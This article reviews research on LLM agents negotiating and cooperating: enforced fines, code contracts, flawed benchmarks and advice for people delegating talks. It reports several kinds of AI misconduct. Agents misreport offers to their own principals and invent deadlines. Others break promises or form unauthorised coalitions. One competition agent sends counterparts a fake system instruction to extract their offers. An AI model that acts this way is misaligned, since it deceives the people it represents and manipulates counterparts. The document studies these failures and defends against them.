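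The last column of the table addresses a common worry that competition between AI products will favour the most selfish agents. Competition did favour them when there was no mechanism, and the more cooperative models lost users while welfare fell almost to zero. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that handled cooperation well scored best and came to dominate. These results are calculated from the scores of existing models and don't account for new models designed to exploit the rules.

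### A written ban compared with enforced fines

Tewolde and colleagues compared binding rules with no rules, not with an instruction to cooperate. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a rule with an instruction, in a market where cooperation between the agents is harmful. Two firms repeatedly choose how much of two products to make, and they can collude by dividing the market so that each specialises in one product.

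With no rule, severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs. With a written ban in the firms' prompts, it occurred in 40, a difference that could be chance. When a program monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions, the number fell to 5. The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated violations.

The fines may not explain all of the improvement under enforcement. Each firm also received a notice every round with its current status and advice on how to recover, while the written ban was a fixed text. The program also checked for high concentration and specialisation, the same features the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to keep those measures down without competing much harder.

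Enforcement also depends on catching violations. A penalty deters a self-interested agent if

p × S ≥ gain from breaking the rule

where p is the probability of being penalised and S is the size of the penalty. In the public goods game, the charge of 0.6 works because everyone sees who contributed. If the players caught only half of all free-riders, it would cost a free-rider 0.3 on average, and free-riding would pay again. The charge would have to exceed 1 point.

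Instructions were much more effective in another experiment. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out supply contracts that nobody enforced. Each contract ran for 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. The other side was a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did.

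When told only to maximise their own results, the models broke the contract first in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol was the worst as a customer, typically withholding the last payment once it had received all the goods. Forbidding the models to break the contract first, or telling them they would deal with the other side again, cut the rate to 2.8–13.1%.

The difference may arise because a breach of contract is easier to recognise. A customer can tell whether it has paid, but a firm may not recognise that its own specialisation divides a market. The models also differed, so the comparison can't establish what caused the difference.

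Even an instruction that works restrains only the agent that receives it, and following it can be expensive. In the supply contracts, honest customers earned about as much as a program that kept its word, but honest suppliers earned substantially less than that program. A principal therefore has a financial reason to leave the instruction out, which is the problem a binding rule is meant to solve.

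### Promises, plain language and code

Agents can also make promises to each other, but they often break them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), frontier models made public promises before a one-shot game and broke them in 56.6% of scenarios on average.

Promises became more reliable in some of the ten-round public goods games in *When Agents Lie* (2026). GPT broke 97% of its promises in the first round and 5% in the last. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%, but Llama's barely changed, from 89% to 90%. The falling rates could mean that agents kept more of their promises or that they promised less.

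Some agents seem to lose track of what they agreed. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents sharing a limited supply claimed more than there was in 15.7% of rounds. A judge model found that agents had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of those rounds. The paper suggests that they failed to recall the agreement when they acted. A fine might do little to prevent such lapses, but software that carries out the agreement automatically would prevent them.

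*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested such software in a two-player game called CT-Bench. The players cross a board of coloured squares, and moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

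In the version that Wyse and colleagues focused on, players promise to pay for some of each other's moves instead of trading chips directly, but they can fail to pay when the time comes. Players failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models. Some of these failures may have been unintentional, because a player can run out of chips.

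Wyse and colleagues then let players negotiate a contract before the first move. A code contract listed the squares each player would pay for, and a program transferred the chips. A player that couldn't pay scored zero. Under a plain-language contract, a judge model reread the whole negotiation each turn and decided whether it covered the proposed move.

Code contracts raised the players' joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum, averaged over all boards. The form of the contract mattered most on boards where neither player could finish without the other. On these boards, both players finished in 79% of games with a code contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a plain-language contract.

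Plain-language and code contracts both covered about 2.6 of the four squares that the two players needed between them in each game, so the players still had to make further deals. They made about 1.4 further deals per game with a code contract, but only 0.7 with a plain-language one. The looser plain-language contracts apparently gave them false confidence. When players turned down a further deal, they said that their contract already covered them 94% of the time if it was in plain language, compared with 74% if it was in code.

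On half of the boards, one player could finish alone but the other needed help. Code contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player could have asked for something in return, since it didn't need a deal to finish, but it usually got nothing. The contract made the exchange reliable but didn't make the stronger player's agent bargain better.

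A third type of contract let players trade the points they would get for finishing, so the weaker player could offer points in exchange for help. These deals were often lopsided. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was due to receive any points from the other.

Wyse and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and each model played only against itself. Most models played each board once per contract type. The gap between 46% and 79% is large, but stronger models may be better at noticing when an agreement is incomplete.

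### Norms that agents form themselves

Agents sometimes make rules without being asked. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks with private deadlines and one shared computer to run their code on. The agents bid credits for time on the computer and could also negotiate in private. The researchers instructed them in the prompt to decide mainly by the bids.

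Agents running on recent frontier models added rules of their own. They took turns, returned favours and cited earlier decisions as precedents. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, and another later applied this as the established rule. Some gave up a better slot to keep an earlier deal, and one of them explained that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it means giving something up.

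These norms depended on memory. GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of negotiation rounds and returned favours in 18%, but did neither when their memory lasted only one round. The norms also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 cited or protected its reputation in 30% of rounds, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reciprocity, coalitions or concern for reputation.

This result may differ from the poor results for reputation in the social dilemmas because the coding agents kept dealing with the same four others and could talk to them, while the players in the dilemmas changed partners every round. The coding agents' norms could also break down, and some runs ended in bidding wars.

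Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these norms made the group better or worse off, or whether agents would punish someone who broke them. Some norms clearly hurt outsiders. In up to 6% of rounds, depending on the model, agents in a coalition favoured each other over an outsider with a similar claim. Two agents that take turns winning an auction may also be doing what competition law calls bid rotation, without their principals' authorisation.

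### Checking the messages between agents

Binding rules could also be built into the software that connects agents. Two widely used standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. They govern how messages are sent, but not whether an offer makes sense. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes adding negotiation rules to A2A, along with a program that checks each message before delivery.

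The rules define which messages an agent can send, such as an offer, an acceptance or an exit. For example, the program blocks an offer that allocates more than 100% of something or is sent after the deadline. If an agent's new offer is worse for that agent than its previous one, the program allows it but flags it as a possible mistake.

In the test, two agents divided two goods, each worth twice as much to one agent as to the other. Giving each agent the good it values more yields the highest joint value, 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300. With free conversation, two Llama models agreed in at least 93% of trials and captured about 75% of the possible value, no more than an even split would. With fixed message types, they agreed every time and captured 76–84%. Adding the checker made the results less variable but hardly changed the average value.

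A three-party version succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. The agents had to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks within six rounds, which may have been too hard for a small model. Because of a flaw in the experiment, every trial used the same strict message format, so the effect of the format is unknown. The checker also doesn't force agents to honour a deal, so it can complement an enforceable contract but not replace one.

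### Where binding rules fall short

An agent has to understand a rule to respond to the rewards it offers for good conduct, so a complicated rule can be no better than no rule for a weak model. The A2A experiment included an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One Llama model bid its true value in all 30 auctions, and the other did so in only one. In the stag hunt of Tewolde and colleagues, contracts helped GPT-4o and Qwen3 little or not at all, although the other mechanisms helped both.

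Contracts with payments also require something the parties can transfer. In the earlier example of the developer, funder and residents, large/high was the only deal that all three could accept, and it gave them 70, 60 and 60 points. Small/high has a higher total but gives the developer only 30. If points were money, the residents could pay the developer 35 and the funder could pay it 10. The developer would then have 75, the funder 80 and the residents 65, all more than under large/high. But if the residents' points stand for quiet streets, the residents can't transfer those, and they may not have the cash to pay instead.

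Multi-issue bargaining with private scores also differs from a social dilemma because the parties have to find a deal before a contract can help. In the public goods game, everyone knows which move is cooperative, and the only problem is getting players to choose it. In the games of Sarker and colleagues, accepted deals were already final, so no party could break one. The failures came from parties voting against workable deals.

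Enforcement can even make an unfair outcome more secure. If any two of the developer, funder and residents can pass a deal, the developer and funder may settle on large/low, which is worth only 10 points to the residents. The residents could otherwise win one of them back with a better offer, but a binding contract prevents that.

A contract can also bind an agent to a bad deal. In a study by Sajja and colleagues, models negotiated their own supply contracts, and 15.1% of the agreements left at least one side worse off than no deal. The problem was worst when prices and deliveries were very uncertain. In one such setting, only three of nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. The agents included terms for shortages or other surprises only when the prompt encouraged them to, and those terms did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. Strictly enforcing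 a bad contract would prevent the harmed side from protecting itself by ceasing to perform it, which is the only protection it has.

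## Do results from these games carry over to real negotiations?

Much of the evidence so far comes from the six-party game of Abdelnabi and colleagues. The game differs from real talks in obvious ways, and an agent may also be able to score well in it without negotiating at all.

### Finding a deal without talking

García and colleagues had a single GPT-4o mini agent propose deals from the public description of each game. It found a feasible deal in nine of ten games, about as often as six agents did by negotiating. Revising its proposal over six rounds did not improve its results.

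Only about one in ten randomly chosen deals would be feasible, so this wasn't luck. The public description reveals a lot about what the parties want, including that the environmental group fears for local dolphins and sea lions and that the neighbouring cities want compensation for lost tourism. So the lead party can guess, without asking anyone, that a moderate payment is safer than none.

García and colleagues conclude that the game doesn't measure cooperation, communication or negotiation skill. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the lone agent did worse than the group under a longer prompt. But a high success rate is not enough to show that a model negotiates well.

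They also argue that agents have no reason to improve a deal once it is feasible. By their count, 62 of the base game's 77 feasible deals are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. They describe the game as "almost zero-sum" from that point. That doesn't follow, because deals on the front can have different totals. All four deals in the earlier example of the developer, funder and residents are on the front, yet their totals range from 180 to 220. In the base game, the average score per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 across the feasible deals. In game 3, only 34 of 89 feasible deals are on the front, so most could be improved for one party without hurting another. The weakness is in the success rate, which counts the worst feasible deal the same as the best.

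### A simple program that beats several models

The simple program that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran on these games uses no language model. Each party in turn takes the current deal and raises its own score one issue at a time, in random order, stopping as soon as the deal reaches that party's threshold. No party has information about the others' scores.

The three-party example shows why this can work. Suppose all three must consent and the developer opens with large/low. The funder has 70 points and changes nothing. The residents have only 10. If they raise the compensation first, the deal becomes large/high, which gives them 60, so they stop. The developer and the funder are also above their thresholds, so the deal stands. If the residents change the size first, they end up at small/high, and the developer then changes that deal. The parties eventually reach large/high, the only deal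 that none of them wants to change, without anyone working out what the others need.

The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a feasible deal, followed by the percentage that met all six thresholds.

| Game | Program | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 63 / 47 | 81 / 33 | 85 / 0 |
| Game 1 | 79 / 70 | 65 / 10 | 80 / 30 |
| Game 2 | 68 / 58 | 70 / 40 | 30 / 15 |
| Game 3 | 83 / 82 | 86 / 81 | 80 / 80 |

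On the base game, the program beat eight of the 14 models that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran, including Llama 3.3 70B (60%) and GPT-4o mini (55%). Only two of the 14 met all six thresholds more often than the program.

The program's advantage is that each party stops when it has enough. GPT-4o mini's low score may reflect its habit of abandoning acceptable deals rather than weak bargaining. The program can't persuade, bluff or spot a bluff, so a model can match its score without these skills.

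The details of the rule matter, though. Abdelnabi and colleagues had reported only 37% on the base game for a similar program that started with each party's most important issues. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce that figure because the program's original code was unavailable.

### The base game has become too easy

The two DeepSeek models trained on R1's reasoning nearly solved the base game, reaching feasible deals in at least 90% of games. Both date from January 2025 and are small compared with today's best models, so base-game scores are no longer useful for comparing strong models. The game's materials have also been public for years, and newer models may have been trained on them.

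Raising the parties' thresholds makes the game harder again. Abdelnabi and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and kept everything else the same:

| Feasible deals, out of 720 | Final deal feasible | Lead party proposed a feasible deal at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 81% | 100% |
| 30 | 65% | 85% |
| 17 | 30% | 70% |

The fall from 81% to 65% is a difference of only about three games and could be chance, but the fall to 30% is not. With 17 feasible deals, GPT-4 still found one in most games but usually did not finish with one. Having fewer feasible deals makes guessing harder. It is unclear whether it also makes talking more useful, because García and colleagues tested their lone agent only with the normal thresholds.

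Real votes are another way to make the game harder. In Sarker and colleagues' version, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in fewer than half of the games without trust scores. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly always reached one, so this version may soon be too easy as well.

### Scoring errors and too many building projects

At least one scoring error in the original code could lower the success rate, while others inflated it. The prompt told models to mark their deals with special tags, but the scoring script searched the public answer for option codes instead of using the tags. A model that wrote "a loan of 200 dollars" instead of "option A2" could lose credit for a good deal.

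When a model left out a formatting tag, the software could send its private reasoning to all the other parties, which changed the negotiation itself. García and colleagues found such formatting failures in 39–67% of answers from the four smallest models for which they report this measure, but in almost none from the larger ones. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used the original study's measure of how often agents revealed their secret scores and found that most of the leaks it flagged in their own runs came from this fault, so a small model could have a high leak rate because it left out tags.

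Researchers disagree even about how many deals are feasible in the base game. García and colleagues count 77 after correcting what they describe as a bug, while Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated the calculation and got 55. The faults matter most for weak models, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues don't think the faults invalidate the original results.

The narrow range of stories is a bigger obstacle to applying the results elsewhere. All five original games are about construction projects. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used the original prompt to generate ten more, all ten were too. Removing words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt produced other subjects, including a military budget and the planning of a conference, but these stories need score sheets before anyone can play them. Model rankings already change between the five original games, so they are a poor guide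 to how a model would do in a wage dispute or a peace negotiation.

### Games made from climate position papers

Negotiators often build real agreements out of many smaller deals, rather than settling everything in a single package at the end. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models this process with a game, drawing on interviews with humanitarian negotiators and accounts of climate conferences. In the game, two players at a time agree to add commitments, and nobody can withdraw a commitment later. Each player's final score depends on how far the commitments satisfy the goals it supports and the goals it opposes.

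This creates a trap that the six-party game can't test, because nothing in that game is binding until the final deal. Suppose A offers B a bundle of two measures. The first is worth 30 points to each of them, and the second gives A 10 points but takes 25 from B. B would gain 5 points by accepting, so an agent that only checks whether an offer beats the present situation would agree. But B could refuse the bundle and agree to the first measure alone later, for the full 30 points.

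The "real negotiation data" are position papers from an exercise in which participants played countries at a climate negotiation. To turn the papers into games, GPT-5.2 extracted what each party wanted to achieve or avoid, merged similar goals, and rated each party's support for each goal on a five-point scale. It then listed the actions each party could take and linked them to the goals. The resulting games have 22 players and 45 goals. When the researchers repeated the conversion five times, the lists of actions were very similar (0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the goals varied more (0.79).

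No language model negotiated in these games. Benac and colleagues tested three planning rules, all of which knew every player's preferences, and compared the players' total score with what they would get by acting alone:

| How the rule judges a deal | Change in total score (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Expects others to carry out credible threats | +26.6 ± 9.8 |
| Looks only at the immediate gain | +18.9 ± 7.6 |
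| Assumes good outcomes will happen anyway, so sees only the costs | −82.7 ± 51.4 |

The difference between the top two rules could be chance. The paper reports results for five games, which seem to be the five conversions of the same papers, in which case they all describe one exercise. It also doesn't compare the results with what the human participants agreed, so they can't show whether any rule does as well as human negotiators.

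In artificial games of the same type, the best rule depended on the payoffs. The rule based only on costs did badly in the climate games but did best in games where most goals harmed the players. Benac and colleagues also trained two reinforcement learning agents, though only on artificial games, and both did worse on average than no negotiation. These methods are too different from language models for us to infer much about language models from the results. The game format is useful, though, and researchers could now run language models in it.

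### Simulating the 2019 Flemish coalition talks

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) compared a simulated negotiation with the real one that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, when the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld formed a government. The researchers trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 on each party's manifesto, because they expected an ordinary chatbot to be too neutral and agreeable to defend a party line. During the simulated talks, each model could also look up passages from its party's manifesto.

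The N-VA model also played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks, with instructions to act as a neutral broker. Over four rounds, it drafted and revised an agreement on each of 22 policy topics. The researchers ran the whole simulation three times, which produced 2,629 provisions. Another model, Qwen3.6, then compared each one with the agreement that the parties had actually adopted:

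| Origin of the provision | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept intact from a manifesto | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Weakened from a manifesto | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Combined from several manifesto passages | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| In an opening position but no manifesto | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Invented during the talks | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| All provisions | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

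The paper emphasises that 45.8% of provisions were at least partly present in the real agreement. But most of the partial matches had the right general commitment with an added number or institution that wasn't in the real text. Much of the absent material was also invented detail, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. The match was best for education, where 23.2% of provisions were fully present, and poor for finance and the budget, at 1.1%.

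These figures need a baseline like the lone agent of García and colleagues. Coalition agreements draw heavily on the parties' manifestos, so a program that copied promises from them might match the real agreement just as well. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the negotiation added anything. The base model may also have seen the 2019 agreement in training, and no human experts checked the grades. The figures measure only how much of the simulated agreement appears in the real one, so anything the simulation missed doesn't lower them.

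Van Mulders and colleagues gave each party points for provisions that came from its manifesto, with more points for those that survived intact. N-VA got 40.0% of the points with 50.0% of the coalition's seats, CD&V got 31.8% with 27.1%, and Open Vld got 28.2% with 22.9%, so the smaller parties did better than their size would suggest. That is plausible, because the three parties together had 70 of the parliament's 124 seats and no two of them had a majority. But the score is a rough measure of who won, because it gives a clause on animal welfare the same weight as one on education.

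The simulation also fixed the coalition in advance. Real parties can threaten to leave and govern with someone else, or go into opposition, but these agents had neither option. The simulation therefore leaves out the best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is central to multi-party bargaining.

### What real talks add

Every message in the six-party game is public, but real coalitions often form in private. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave private communication to future work. Models used private messages very differently in the games studied in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where agents can campaign to become manager. Claude sent 43.2 private messages per 100 agent turns, and 19.6 of them offered a reward for a vote. GPT-4o sent 17.7, but only 0.5 were such offers, and Grok sent just one message of any kind. The paper describes the agents as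 unreliable deal partners overall. Side deals like these could help a group find a package that everyone accepts, or help two parties shut out a third, and these games don't show which is more likely.

The scorable games also fix each party's threshold for the whole negotiation. In a real negotiation, the people an agent represents may change their threshold partway through. If the residents in the earlier example raised theirs from 55 to 65, no deal would satisfy all three parties, and an agent that had already promised its support would have to withdraw it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent bargaining for one person respects that person's current limit and asks before exceeding its authority. It doesn't test how several other parties would react when an agent's instructions change.

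The 20 linked games of Sarker and colleagues come closest to a long relationship, but the agents' only memory is their trust scores. They can't remember that another party owes them a favour, or offer support now in return for support on the next project. The coding agents that shared a computer did return favours, but they were competing for time on it rather than negotiating several issues together.

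There is also little evidence on how agents deal with people in groups. O'Neill and colleagues had people play a conquest game against three AI opponents. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three, helped by a model that recommended moves, commented on their own ideas or acted for them. Both studies used short games, whereas a union leader or a minister has to defend the deal to other people afterwards and may reject an offer that looks good on a score sheet.

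## What follows for people who let an agent negotiate for them?

A union leader who sends an agent into talks wants it to put the union first, while the other parties want an agent that will settle. An agent can't always do both, so the leader has to decide how hard it may push for the union and how much it may concede to reach a deal.

### When loyalty and joint benefit conflict

Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent should pursue its principal's goals "selfishly" and cooperate only when both sides gain. Someone who gives an agent access to their bank account doesn't want it to donate their money to charity, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely.

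The opposing argument is about the effect on the group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the concern that harmless quirks in individual agents could add up to bad results for everyone. Hard bargaining could also lead to bad results for everyone if every principal asked for it.

Suppose two agents can share a surplus of 100 points. Two flexible agents get 50 each. A hard bargainer gets 60 against a flexible agent, which gets 40. Two hard bargainers also split the surplus evenly when they agree, but if 10% of their talks collapse, each averages 45. Each agent therefore does better by bargaining hard, whatever the other does (60 instead of 50, or 45 instead of 40), yet when both do so, they each get less than two flexible agents would. This is a social dilemma, and it gets worse when agents are loyal to the people they represent.

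If 30% of those talks collapse, each hard bargainer averages only 35, so an agent that meets one does better by giving way and taking 40. In this example, when the collapse rate is above 20%, even an agent that cares only about its own principal should be flexible with a hard opponent.

Negotiations collapse more often when more parties are involved. If everyone must consent, and each counterpart independently has a 90% chance of accepting a tough demand, the demand passes 90% of the time with one counterpart but only 59% with five. A negotiating style that works in two-party tests can therefore be too risky in a larger negotiation, even for a user who cares only about their own outcome.

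The two positions still conflict when a deal doesn't need everyone's consent. In the earlier example, the developer and the funder could shut out the residents, and a loyal agent for the developer should take that chance. A veto would help the residents, but making the agent more agreeable might not, because it could agree with the funder instead.

### How people's instructions affect the deals

The largest test of delegation so far is an international competition run by MIT researchers and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In the competition, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations, all between two parties, over the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance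 (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest).

Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more points overall but fewer per deal. Dominant agents earned more from each deal but reduced joint value.

Warm agents may have scored lower per deal because they also closed harder deals, rather than because they conceded more. Suppose a cold agent closes five easy deals for 60 points each, while a warm agent closes the same five for the same points and three harder ones for 40 each. The warm agent averages 52.5 points per deal instead of 60, but it earns 420 points in total instead of 300. The instructions also differed in many ways besides warmth, so the skill of the people who wrote them may explain part of the result.

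An agent can be both warm and dominant. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) covers a later version of the study, with over 180,000 negotiations. It describes an agent instructed to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. This agent reached deals and claimed a good share of their value. Another agent, instructed to use ruthless tactics, struggled to claim value because its counterparts walked away so often.

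Tone made less difference when Anthropic tried delegation with real goods. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then struck 186 deals, each between one buyer and one seller, worth just over $4,000 in total. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and they may have had better things to sell.

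Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that instructions mattered more in an experimental marketplace where people wrote prompts for agents that bargained for them. According to Qian and colleagues' summary, outcomes varied more between agents than between people negotiating directly, which suggests that differences between the people writing the prompts affect the negotiations. An agent may even amplify these differences, because it can apply the same poor instruction in every negotiation, whereas a person might notice the problem and adjust.

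These results are compatible if what people tell an agent about their wants matters more than the tone they ask it to use. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) offers some support. Employees in six offices each had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading tastes, then sent an agent to trade a book for them. Agents ranked 61% of pairs of books the same way their owners did, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. As in Project Deal, though, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

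People may not notice when their agent negotiates badly, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that it negotiated well. In Project Deal, the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 less than Claude Opus 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 more when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle.

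### What agents reveal about their principals

An agent that needs to know what its principal wants also has more information it could reveal. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five agents that each managed a separate simulated calendar and together scheduled five meetings in a row. Each meeting had three participants, and it succeeded only if all three put it in the same slot without disrupting earlier meetings. Agents could see only their own calendars, so they had to send messages to find a time.

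Many slots already contained errands, and moving one carried a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 points. The table shows the results for these games. Extra cost is the number of points an agent's principal incurred above its share of the points in the best possible schedule. The unfairness score measures how far that burden was from the group's average, and the leakage score measures how much the other agents learned about the principal's calendar.

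| Model | Meetings scheduled | Extra cost | Unfairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

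GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little, but its principals had by far the highest extra cost. Zou and colleagues explain that revealing little can deprive the other agents of information they need to share the burden fairly. When every errand cost the same, so agents had less to reveal, GPT-5.4 Mini's extra cost was only 0.40, in line with other models.

Llama 4 Maverick is a counterexample, because it revealed even less and had the lowest extra cost. Part of its advantage may be an artefact, since the measure leaves out meetings that the agents failed to schedule. Still, its result suggests that an agent can sometimes protect its principal's privacy without much extra cost. One easy step is for the agent to share a constraint without the reason for it. The others may need to know that Tuesday morning is hard to move, but not that the principal has a medical appointment.

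In ordinary bargaining, the other side may also try to extract secrets. One of the top agents in the MIT competition sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and assured them it wouldn't see the answers. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its counterparts rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition.

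### Setting limits before the talks begin

Ordinary code should check every proposal and acceptance against the principal's threshold before the agent can send it, because some models add up the points incorrectly. The check works only if the principal has scored every issue that could come up. The principal must also be able to change the threshold during the talks if their best alternative to a deal changes.

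Keeping the threshold in that program and out of the agent's prompt would also stop the agent from revealing it. But the agent would have to work from a list of goals and learn by trial which deals the program blocks, which could waste rounds. A patient opponent might still infer the limit from the deals the agent never accepts. Whether the extra secrecy is worth it probably depends on how well the model resists tricks like the fake instruction.

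An agent with a threshold can still concede too much above it, so it needs a written mandate that specifies a target, how far to concede, and in return for what. If all three parties must consent, the developer could instruct its agent to open with a large project and low compensation, to offer high compensation once the residents refuse, and to reject anything worth less than 55 points. An agent told only to "be tough" would have to guess all of this, and might hold out until the talks failed.

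The mandate should also cover how the agent behaves, because telling an agent to ask for more can make it more deceptive, as happened in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game.

Another useful instruction is to compare several offers before accepting one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents, again one buyer and one seller at a time. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The customers and businesses were synthetic, so the size of the bias may differ in a real market.

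Some evidence suggests that this kind of preparation helps. The overall winner of the MIT competition had instructions to rank its goals, value each issue, set a walk-away point and assess the other side before the talks began. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and was in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 99th for the joint value it created. However, its prompt combined many techniques, so the result doesn't show how much any one of them contributed.

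### Testing the agent against difficult counterparts

A principal should test the agent with the same model, mandate and role it will have in the real talks. At least one test counterpart should be greedy, to show how much the agent gives up under pressure. Another should be a blocking agent. The agent passes if it helps the remaining parties reach a deal without the blocker, and fails if it joins the blocker in voting down workable deals, as the hard bargainers in Sarker and colleagues' study often did. The tests should also include an opponent that sends fake instructions and a negotiation with no acceptable deal, where the agent should walk away.

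Many experiments on multi-party negotiation use about 20 games per condition, which is too few to reliably reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs in 1% of negotiations has an 82% chance of never appearing in 20 tests, and a 13% chance of never appearing in 200. Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough to identify consistent winners, but finding rare, serious mistakes may take more.

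Rare mistakes matter because companies use agents for deals that are too small or too numerous for people to negotiate individually. Liang and Xu point out that automation multiplies systematic errors as well as gains. An agent that accepts a loss-making contract in 1% of negotiations would accept about 100 in 10,000 supplier negotiations.

### Approving the final terms

Project Deal had no approval step, and one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend deploying agents this way in the real world. But having a person approve the deal is not enough.

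In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used 11,200 runs of seven two-party games to test what a principal's involvement adds. A language model played the principal, who briefed the agent, answered its questions during the talks and had to approve the final deal. In the comparison runs, the agent negotiated alone from a written description of the same preferences.

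Full involvement raised the principal's payout by 13.7% on average. A briefing at the start, followed by passive replies, raised it by 7.0%. Passive replies alone, such as "I'll leave it to you", didn't improve it (−0.3%). A person who approves whatever the agent brings back is therefore unlikely to improve the outcome much, and a good briefing may be the best use of limited time.

The gains were largest in haggling over a price (35.8%) and splitting $100 (25.9%), where one side's gain is the other's loss. Involvement made no significant difference in two games about dividing several kinds of items, where a good trade can benefit both sides. It seems to have helped principals claim more rather than helped the parties find better deals, so these results are only weak evidence that involvement would help a group reach agreement.

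Involvement also roughly doubled the rate at which agents made false statements to the other side, invented deadlines or offered terms outside the negotiation. In 14.3% of games, agents misled or improperly pressured their own principals. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. This misconduct persisted even when the principal was passive, and it did not correlate with payouts, so a principal who looks only at the result wouldn't detect it.

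The terms a principal approves should come directly from the negotiation record, not from the agent's summary. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work for different people, has a version of this safeguard in its purchasing task. The purchase, sale and approval records must match on item, quantity and unit price, and the buyer's agent may record an order only once the terms and the approval are valid.

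In a multi-party negotiation, a late refusal can undo a deal that everyone else has accepted. People who use an agent can reduce this risk by approving a range of deals in advance and asking the agent to check with them only if the final deal falls outside that range.

### Enforceable agreements and who pays for mistakes

If another party could gain by breaking its word, the agent should seek an enforceable agreement. The agreement would also bind the agent's own principal, so the threshold check and the approval have to come before the agent commits. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payment Protocol as one tool for recording that commitment. It uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" for payments that agents initiate. A signature can help establish what the principal authorised, but it doesn't show whether the deal was good.

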